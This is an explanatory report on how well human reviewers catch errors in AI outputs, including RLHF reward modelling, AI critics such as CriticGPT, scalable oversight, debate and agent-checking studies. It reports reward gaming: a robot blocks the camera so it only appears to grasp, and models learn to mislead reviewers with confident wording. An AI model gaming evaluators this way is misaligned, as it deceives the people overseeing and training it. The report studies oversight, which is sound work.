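# How well people can check AI outputs, with and without AI-written critiques

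## What human checking of model outputs is for

Language models produce answers, programs and proofs that can read well and still be wrong. People check this output so that developers can use their verdicts to train models, and so that everyone else can know whether a particular answer is safe to rely on. Research papers call these people evaluators, labelers, raters or contractors, and this report calls them all reviewers.

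In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems whose authors already had solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company initially believed that the model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded that it was incorrect after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians examined the argument. The case illustrates how hard it is to check proofs, but it doesn't measure how well mathematicians do so, because OpenAI described the exercise as a fast sprint and had a stake in the proof being right. Scientific American reported that most submissions in the same round looked like "very convincing nonsense", and that experts soon raised doubts about solutions that had seemed credible at first.

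A mistaken verdict, such as accepting a bad proof, can do more damage if it goes into training data than if only one reader relies on it, because a model then learns from the mistake.

### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Reviewers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the 2022 paper's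 recipe as the standard one.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model replaces the contractors in this last step, its scores also miss whatever they overlooked when ranking.

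The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(reviewer prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score. Equal scores mean that reviewers split evenly. Training infers the scores from reviewers' choices. If 70 percent of reviewers choose B, the reward model should score B higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

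Now suppose that A is correct, while B contains a false statement that no reviewer notices and has a more confident style. If 70 percent choose B for its style, B gets the extra 0.85 in reward, and the false statement does not reduce it. The language model then learns to write more answers like B. The reviewers rewarded B's style rather than its error, but errors often come with qualities that people like. For example, a proof that looks complete but has a gap is more pleasing than an admission that the problem is still open.

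More data does not cure this. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless reviewers by assuming a 10 percent chance that any given choice was random, which is sensible for slips that go either way. An error that reviewers consistently miss is another matter. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a theoretical account of the difference. In Xing's model the log-odds of a reviewer's choice are

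ℓ = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in quality that the reviewer would see after full deliberation, β is the attention that this difference receives, and η is a pull towards one answer for reasons such as order or format. When β is close to zero, a large difference in quality produces nearly even votes, and the reward model reads it as a small difference. The number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so half the attention means four times the labels. With no attention, no number of labels is enough.

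Uneven attention can also make fitted scores rank answers in the wrong order. Xing constructs a case with three answers, in which A is best and C is worst, and reviewers' attention is ten times as strong when they compare B with C as when they compare A with C. Most reviewers choose the better answer in every pair, yet the fitted scores put B above A because B's win over C looks much more decisive. The example doesn't show how often real reward models go wrong in this way. Xing does find cyclic patterns that no single score can represent in public votes on pairs of language models. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but so might voters who want different things.

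OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot in the first experiments that was rewarded for an error. It was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reviewers, who had only one camera angle, approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which improved what the reviewers could see.

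Human ratings are still useful, since they can evidently reduce errors that reviewers notice. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21 percent of their trained model's outputs, against 41 percent for GPT-3. They also found that people who had contributed no training data preferred the trained model at about the same rate as those who had. This is good evidence that the model was not just fitted to the tastes of the 40 people who supplied that data, but the comparison cannot reveal errors that both groups miss. Researchers dispute the main evidence on whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading in practice.

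### Producing, finding and confirming

RLHF depends on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, called this "a very general principle" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. The formal counterpart in computer science is NP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can verify quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve.

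But these examples favour the view that checking is easy. A Sudoku has a short, complete list of rules, so a checker who has gone through the list is finished. Problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to verify, so NP problems cannot show that verification is easy elsewhere. Someone reading a program or a legal argument has no complete list of the ways it could be wrong.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of model-written code that looks right but isn't. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. The model's code converts the requested path to its full form and then checks whether that text starts with `/safedir`. This check also accepts `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`, which starts with the same eight characters but is in a different directory.

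Three tasks are possible here, and the claim that checking is easier runs them together:

- **Producing** means writing a function that keeps outsiders out.
- **Finding** means reading the finished program, with no hint that anything is wrong, and thinking of the similarly named directory.
- **Confirming** means deciding whether the program fails after someone has said "try a directory with a similar name".

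Confirming a flaw is plainly the easiest task. The reviewer runs the function on one bad path, or traces it by hand, and if the path gets through, the flaw is real. Finding a flaw is much closer to writing the program. A reviewer who thinks of the similarly named directory while reading would probably have thought of it while writing, and one who doesn't will probably approve the program. Finding also has no natural end, because a reviewer who has found nothing after ten minutes cannot tell whether the program is sound or has a flaw that takes longer to find.

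Leike's example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* fits this reading. He observes that people are "not that good at finding all the bugs in code", and that judging a possible bug is much easier once another model has pointed it out. His argument is about confirming bugs, and it gives no reason to expect that the unaided reviewers basic RLHF relies on will find them. The problem also grows as models improve, because their remaining mistakes become subtler, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges.

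### Critiques, scalable oversight and debate

A critique is a written comment that points out a specific flaw in an output, and a critic is a model trained or prompted to write critiques. The critic searches for flaws so that the reviewer only has to judge whether its critiques are correct. OpenAI tried this with summaries in 2022 and with code in 2024, when the critic was called CriticGPT.

CriticGPT's comment on the path check helps a reviewer but leaves some problems for the reviewer to find. It correctly warns that a similarly named directory defeats the check, and that symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) could do so too. It suggests using the Python function `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method. A reviewer can confirm the first warning in a minute, and the suggested function does fix the directory problem. But the function only compares the text of paths,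 and the program never resolves links, so a link inside `/safedir` that leads elsewhere would still pass the check. A reviewer who only applied the suggested function would improve the program but leave it insecure. The critique also misses a smaller defect in the program's next line, which raises a `FileAccessError`. Python has no built-in error with that name, so the program needs to define it somewhere else.

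AI critics also report flaws that do not exist, which researchers call hallucinated bugs. Rejecting one can take more effort than confirming a real flaw, because the reviewer has no faulty code path to run. How much critiques help therefore depends on whether reviewers can tell good ones from bad ones, which only experiments can show.

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task. These include critiques and assistants that look up evidence for fact-checkers. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher describes the worry as the point where a model's ability to generate overtakes people's ability to supervise.

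Debate is a more ambitious proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, typically a person who knows less than they do, decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge should hear about flaws that he or she would have missed. Like critiques, debate depends on people being able to assess objections they could not have come up with themselves.

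### Where people still check in 2026

Machines now do part of this work. Where a program can check whether an answer is right, as in much of mathematics, developers train models directly on the result, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models also write much of the data that people once wrote. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert judges that this synthetic data has largely replaced human-written data for example answers. He finds the evidence more mixed for preference ratings. Academic studies report that ratings by models work about as well as human ones, yet leading laboratories still treat human ratings as a competitive advantage. They also pay for them, and Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at around $500,000. People also still supply the ground truth, the answer key used to score models and reviewers.

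People also check model outputs when they review code, where a missed flaw goes straight into use. Automated tests help, but they cover only what their author thought of, and the path check would pass every test that did not include a similarly named directory. Careful reading is slow. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues asked to write critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they took a median of around fifty minutes per example, on answers that OpenAI calls quite short. A reviewer cannot check an entire codebase at that pace.

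Research results may be the hardest model outputs to accept without checking. For the second round of First Proof, later in 2026, the organisers paid expert graders, who spent two days together at Harvard judging the models' proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* quotes one organiser, the mathematician Lauren Williams, who calls this grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. The count is a range partly because some proofs were hard to grade, with flaws on the line between minor and serious. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, would remove much of this labour, although people would still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

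Outside mathematics, reviewers often lack the materials for a check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out computational research with some independence. Developers had released code for 83 percent of the systems, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or execution records a reviewer needs to repeat a run and check its result. The sample is small and consists of public systems, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

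## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

To score reviewers, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong. Establishing this ground truth is often the most expensive part of a study, and the method affects how good reviewers appear to be.

### Getting an answer key

For code, the answer key that takes the least work is a set of tests that reviewers don't see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. Once the tests exist, scoring another thousand programs takes almost no extra work.

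Tests can fail correct programs, though, because they check for a detail that the task never mentioned. A reviewer who accepts such a program then appears to have missed an error. Tests can also pass incomplete programs because they don't cover the whole task, and a reviewer who spots the gap then appears to have raised a false alarm. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Reaching that estimate took a lot of skilled work. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five experienced engineers then examined each flagged task.

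When tests cannot determine whether an output is correct, researchers can ask experts to label it without a time limit. Wen and colleagues consider such labels too expensive for large-scale use. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians with internet access answered each of 319 medical questions and assessed a model's answer to it. They reported a median of 29 minutes per question. At that pace, the whole set takes about 300 hours of clinicians' time.

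Even then, the clinicians agreed with the official exam answers only 51 to 59 percent of the time. The researchers excluded from their results 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the official answer. Both clinicians may have been wrong on these, the exam may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ, since most of the clinicians worked in the UK and the exam is American. Excluding these questions makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it probably also removes some of the hardest questions, which makes reviewers look better than they are.

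Planting errors takes less work than finding existing ones, since whoever puts in a flaw knows where it is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used planted errors because natural ones are hard to control. The researchers put one wrong calculation or false premise into each otherwise correct worked solution, then asked participants to find the faulty step and name the type of error. The person who plants a flaw can also write the answer key. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. Raters who were shown these descriptions agreed more often about which critiques were better. OpenAI's 2022 work on summaries also used flaws that the writers had recorded themselves.

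Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automatic checker for a system that answers questions by querying a database. The checker withheld 70 to 100 percent of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that the system itself produced. Much of this gap probably arose because the researchers planted kinds of errors that the checker's checklist covered. An experiment with people would similarly overestimate how many errors reviewers catch if it planted only errors that they know to look for. In contrast, McAleese and colleagues' contractors tried to write bugs that an AI critic would miss. These were harder for people to find than the natural bugs in the study, and more severe on average.

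Errors can also look natural without being representative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84 percent of the model-written faulty programs for human work. But the model mostly wrote tidy programs with a single logical fault, while real students' errors were more diffuse.

Another drawback of natural errors that somebody has already caught is that they are disproportionately easy to catch. Suppose that half of all bugs are easy and half are hard, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the easy bugs and 20 percent of the hard ones. They catch 50 percent overall, but four out of five of the bugs they catch are easy. A second reviewer with the same ability would therefore catch 68 percent of the caught bugs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Collecting more caught bugs does not help, because the hard ones stay under-represented. A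 better plan is to use planted errors for most of the study and pay experts to fully label a smaller random sample of real outputs.

### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. The two mistakes need separate rates:

false acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

false rejection rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

The overall error rate combines them. If w is the share of outputs that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then

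overall error rate = w·a + (1 − w)·r

Someone who relies on the accepted outputs wants to know how many of them are wrong, which is yet another number:

wrong share of accepted outputs = w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)(1 − r))

Papers use "false positive" for opposite mistakes, depending on whether "positive" means that the output is correct or that it contains an error. For Wen and colleagues, a false positive is a wrong output that a reviewer accepts. In Lavinda's *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), it is a fault that the checker wrongly reports in sound work. "Recall" is ambiguous in the same way. In *FindTheFlaws*, it measures the share of correct solutions that reviewers accept, not the share of errors they find.

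The rates also depend on what counts as acceptance. Wen and colleagues asked reviewers how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps from 0 to 100 percent, and counted only answers above 50 percent as acceptance. An answer of 50 percent, meaning the reviewer was completely unsure, therefore counted as a rejection. Counting it as an acceptance would raise the false acceptance rate and lower the false rejection rate, even though reviewers had noticed the same errors.

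In this example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Unaided reviewers accept 40 percent of the wrong outputs and reject 10 percent of the correct ones. With AI-written critiques, both rates are 20 percent.

| | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 300 | 120 | 60 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 700 | 70 | 140 |
| All outputs accepted | 750 | 620 |
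| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 16% | 9.7% |
| Overall error rate | 19% | 20% |

The critiques halve the number of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, a drop of 60, but reviewers also reject 70 more good outputs, so the overall error rate rises slightly. This trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a wrong output is more than about 1.2 times as bad as rejecting a good one, as is surely the case for a security check.

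Whether critiques are worth using also depends on how common errors are. If only 50 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewers' rates stay the same, critiques lead them to reject 10 more wrong outputs and 95 more good ones. Accepting a wrong output would then have to be more than 9.5 times as bad as rejecting a good one for critiques to be worthwhile. A study in which half the outputs contain planted errors can measure well how often reviewers catch wrong outputs and how often they reject good ones, but their overall error rate in the study will not apply to a workplace where wrong outputs are rare.

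It is also worth asking whether the critiques made reviewers better at telling right from wrong or just more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two with the measure

d′ = z(1 − a) − z(r)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. In the example it rises from 1.53 to 1.68, which is a small gain. If the theory's assumptions hold, the unaided reviewers could have cut their false acceptance rate from 40 to about 24 percent just by rejecting 20 percent of correct outputs, with no critiques at all. Most of the apparent benefit is therefore strictness.

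Real checkers show the same trade-off. On a second set of database questions, the checker in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* withheld 55 percent of wrong answers and 49 percent of correct ones, which is barely better than withholding half of all answers at random. A simpler rule, based mainly on whether repeated attempts gave the same result, withheld only 36 percent of wrong answers, but it also withheld only 9 percent of correct ones.

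### What to compare

A study of AI help needs to score people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, all on the same kind of outputs. Suppose reviewers are right 70 percent of the time alone and 80 percent with help from an AI that is right 85 percent of the time. The AI has helped them, but they would have done better to leave the decision to it. A study that didn't score the AI alone would miss this. Recchia and colleagues note that Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that a person and an AI together can do better than either alone, but researchers shouldn't assume this.

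Researchers can also compare reviewers who read critiques with a reviewer who simply follows the AI. If the AI gives a verdict, that reviewer gets the same score as the AI. But a critic may only list possible flaws, so the researcher has to choose a rule in advance, such as rejecting every output in which the critic reports a serious flaw. The rule should use the same critiques that reviewers read. If reviewers with critiques do no better than the rule, their own judgement has not improved accuracy.

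Small design choices can make these comparisons unreliable. Reviewers may do better the second time they see a question, so Wen and colleagues never gave anyone the same question twice. They also did not tell reviewers which model had written an output. McAleese and colleagues compared critiques written by contractors, by an AI critic, and by the two together. They hid who had written each critique and did not let contractors rate their own.

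Counting the flaws reviewers report is not enough, because a longer list will usually include more false flaws as well as more real ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked separately whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug, whether it left out any severe problem, and whether it contained hallucinated bugs or trivial complaints. They also asked for an overall rating, because a critique that identifies one serious bug and makes one false claim may be more useful than one that makes two accurate but trivial complaints.

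Researchers also can't assume that a reported flaw is false because it is missing from the key. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered facts in source passages, had language models answer questions from the altered passages, and asked AI judges to check the answers against the originals. The key recorded only whether an answer repeated the altered fact. When people examined 25 cases that the key counted as false alarms, they found that none was actually a false alarm, and in 22 the judge had found a real, unplanted error. The sample was small and not random, so it doesn't give a general rate, but it shows that someone has to read the unmatched reports before calling them hallucinated.

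### FindTheFlaws

A reviewer can also reject a wrong output for the wrong reason. This counts as a success in the error rates, although the reviewer may just have been lucky. A developer who fixes the supposed flaw will leave the real one in place. The five *FindTheFlaws* datasets let researchers check the reviewer's reason as well as the verdict, because experts recorded where or why most of the flawed solutions go wrong.

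| Dataset | What it contains | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | Two clinicians per question |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct and deliberately flawed solutions in biology, chemistry and physics | Experts, most with a PhD |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and altered solutions, mainly in mathematics and science | The researchers |
| Python650 | Short competition programs, with arguments for and against each | Two programmers per program |
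| CELS | Arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, labelled sentence by sentence | Two or three specialists per argument |

The errors in the medical answers are GPT-4's own, but the researchers chose questions so that about 80 percent of its answers to the full set would be wrong. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts rewrote most of them so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe them. For the programs, GPT-4 inserted a bug, tests confirmed it, and the researchers kept cases in which GPT-4 then failed to detect it. CELS excludes sentences on which the specialists disagreed, including about a fifth of the surgery sentences, so it lacks borderline errors.

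An updated *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports results with newer models. The table below gives people's false acceptance and false rejection rates, converted from the papers' figures, and the best model's score for naming the right error.

| Material | False acceptance, people | False rejection, people | Right error named, people | Right error named, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
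| Medical answers | 56% | 8% | 34% | 80% |
| Programs | 2% | 1% | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 8% | 7% | 60% | 77% |
| Law, by sentence | 18% | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 13% | 1% | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 10% | 9% | 85% | 82% |

The medical result is the most worrying, because a single clinician accepted more than half of the wrong answers and had an overall accuracy of 58 percent. Someone who rejected every answer unread would have scored 72 percent, since 160 of the 222 usable answers were wrong. But the questions were unusually hard and one person is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show how often clinicians accept wrong answers in practice. The programmers did far better, perhaps because they had to support their verdicts with test cases, including one that the program would fail if they rejected it. The surgery figures come from a majority vote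 of three clinicians, so they aren't directly comparable with the medical ones.

Annotators found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program. When asked to name the flaw in such arguments, people gave answers that matched the recorded flaw 26 percent of the time, and the best model did so 40 percent of the time. Recchia and colleagues found that people and models often overlooked subtle errors when the conclusion was right.

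Some of these failures may be differences in wording, because a language model judged whether two descriptions meant the same error. Experts can also reasonably disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. On the science questions, OpenAI's o3 identified the same first error as the experts in only 79 percent of cases, even when given the correct solution alongside the flawed one, so a score of 100 percent is not a realistic target.

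### Altering one item in a verified reference

Few teams can build a dataset like this, but almost anyone can adapt Lavinda's protocol. The researcher takes a piece of work that an expert has verified, makes a copy with exactly one fact changed, and gives the two versions to the checker in separate sessions. This tests whether the checker notices the error in the altered version and whether it reports a nonexistent error in the original.

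In July 2026, Lavinda tested whether the free version of ChatGPT could find errors in a lab report, so the results concern an AI checker rather than people. Lavinda wrote a short report of results for making adipic acid, as a student might present them, and then made five altered versions with changes such as a different melting point or amount of an ingredient. In each session, Lavinda first asked for an ordinary evaluation, then said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT found three of the five errors at the first request and had found all five by the second, so there were none left for the line-by-line check to find.

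One of the two errors ChatGPT initially missed changed 2.75 millilitres of an ingredient to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT accepted the figure, recalculated everything around it, and reported a plausible yield of 51.2 percent. After the hint about the teaching assistant, it recognised the unit error but kept the wrong yield. Lavinda therefore scores finding an error separately from repairing it, which would make sense for human reviewers too. With the sound report, ChatGPT kept the correct yield throughout, but at the last request it became needlessly suspicious of the melting point, calling it "almost too good".

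Reviewers who expect errors may behave differently from those who don't, so a test of everyday checking should not include a hint that something is wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers told clinicians for the last 170 questions that the model did badly on this set. The clinician who worked on every question then agreed with the model less often, 58 percent of the time instead of 69, and with the official answers more often. The other clinicians showed no significant change, and the later questions may have been different, so this evidence is only suggestive.

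Lavinda ran each case once, all the cases came from one experiment, and some of the altered versions changed more than one thing. Even if the cases were independent, detecting three errors out of five is compatible with a true detection rate from about 15 to 95 percent. To estimate a false acceptance rate of around 40 percent to within 10 points either way, a researcher needs roughly 90 wrong outputs, and more if many of them share a source or a reviewer. Estimating the false rejection rate requires a separate set of sound outputs.

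## What reviewers catch and miss without AI help

People given a few minutes to judge a wrong output from a language model often accept it. In one study, programmers accepted 39 percent of wrong answers to coding questions. In another, employees of a technology firm accepted 46 percent of wrong results from an AI agent. Each study had only 12 participants, so these rates are very uncertain. The studies are more useful for showing which errors people miss and why.

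### Answers to programming questions

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They labelled the answers sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52 percent of them. The answers came from GPT-3.5, so that figure is weak evidence of how often current models are wrong.

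They then asked 12 people, mostly students with three to eight years of programming experience, to rate answers to up to eight of the questions. ChatGPT had got five of the eight wrong. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and one written by a person, without being told which was which. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly two minutes per answer.

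Participants missed 39 percent of the wrong answers, even though every participant ran code from at least one answer. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35 percent of the time, and 77 percent of those ChatGPT answers were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so there is no sign that participants were picking out its correct answers.

Running the code would not have exposed many of the errors. In the full set of incorrect answers, the most common problem was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, one user asked why a web page did not display its file upload area, and ChatGPT gave advice about file paths. Code that solves the wrong problem can still run, and only 2 percent of the faults in the code were syntax errors, which a computer reports immediately.

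The programmers in *FindTheFlaws* accepted far fewer wrong programs, but they had precise specifications and were required to supply test cases. How often programmers catch errors in AI-written code depends heavily on whether the task tells them what a correct answer must do.

### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. Its user usually gets a result and a trace, which is a record of the steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such work. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web and displays its trace as text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

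In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts at it failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

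These errors are in the inputs to the calculation, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will not find them. The trace can also mislead people. One participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. Another noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust the result anyway.

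In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39 percent of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was used for different tasks, with only two wrong results per summary, so the checklist's two may have been easier to spot. The participants' reasons are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan without the details of how the agent carried it out.

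The third study tested a new interface that linked the checklist to the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four results with the original interface and four with the new one, and half of each set were wrong. They could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per result. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

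| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results accepted, of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Correct results rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct result | 5.1 | 4.7 |

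The new interface did not help participants catch more wrong results. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants rejected two fewer correct results. They found errors faster, but they also became more confident in their mistakes.

That change in confidence could matter a lot in practice. With the original interface, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, so a team could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. With the new interface the difference disappeared, and the same policy would have caught few errors. The numbers are small, though, and the increase in confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

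The checklist probably caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so it gave participants no independent check. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick next to it.

Everyday checking may well be worse than this. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, and several said they would not put in that much effort in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake.

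### Confident wording and general impressions

Reviewers also judge an answer by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from five language models. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who could look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked which kinds of error each output contained. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

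| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, which had the most. Even if all their reports were right, they caught about 57 percent of the faulty outputs in the cautious group and 9 percent in the authoritative group. The cautious outputs had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

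The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked 300 outputs, about 60 in each of five styles, so a 20 percent error rate means only about 12 faulty outputs. They also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between 2 and 25 percent is too large for either problem to explain easily.

Difficult vocabulary seems to hide errors much less than confidence does. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1 percent of outputs written in simple language and 4.4 percent of those written in complex language, while the researchers found them in 25 and 19 percent.

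A reviewer's overall impression can also affect their judgement of details. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also became more likely to call it factually wrong and self-contradictory, though neither depends on the request. They had apparently decided that the output was bad and then judged its details accordingly. The same habit would lead people to overlook faults in an output that makes a good impression. Seven of Kabir and colleagues' 12 participants said they had overlooked faults because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical, thorough and easy to read.

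Length probably also contributes, though none of these experiments varied it alone. Crowdworkers gave longer outputs higher ratings until repetition became a problem. Longer outputs also take more work to check, and participants in the agent studies complained that the traces were repetitive and tiring. But shortening the traces is not an easy solution, since participants did worst with the flowchart, which was short.

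### Time, knowledge and shortcuts

Most of these reviewers had little time. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error, at a typical rate of over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Kabir and colleagues spent 216 hours labelling their 517 answers, or about 25 minutes each, although they recorded more than correctness. The participants in their study had about a twelfth of that time.

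More time helps only if people look in the right place. With the original agent interface, participants who accepted a wrong result had spent an average of 252 seconds on it, only slightly less than the 271 seconds of those who rejected one. The five-minute limit kept these times close together, so we can't infer from them how participants would have done with an hour. Participants often spent time checking things that were easy to settle, such as calculations or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error in another part of the process. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

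It is unclear how much expertise helps reviewers catch errors. Six of the 12 programmers blamed their mistakes on a lack of knowledge, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it, though a study this small could easily miss a real relation. Knowledge probably matters, since someone who doesn't know that the aquarium has resident prices has no reason to look for them. But it is not enough, because the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* accepted more than half of the wrong answers to hard medical questions.

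Reviewers who check only the answers to difficult questions will miss some errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions people find easy are generally easier for models too, but that larger and more heavily trained models still got some easy questions wrong. The models in that study are now old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers are least likely to look for rare mistakes on easy questions.

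In AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert goes further, arguing that human supervision is not the solution because people rely too much on models and "cannot recognise incorrect results at different difficulty levels". This is too broad a claim about human checking, since programmers who had clear specifications and wrote test cases caught nearly every wrong program. But it is a fair warning about users who have neither clear specifications nor test cases.

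### Checks that take only a click

The participants described so far were all trying to judge the output, because the researchers had asked them to. People may not try in ordinary work, so some systems make the user approve each stage before the next one starts.

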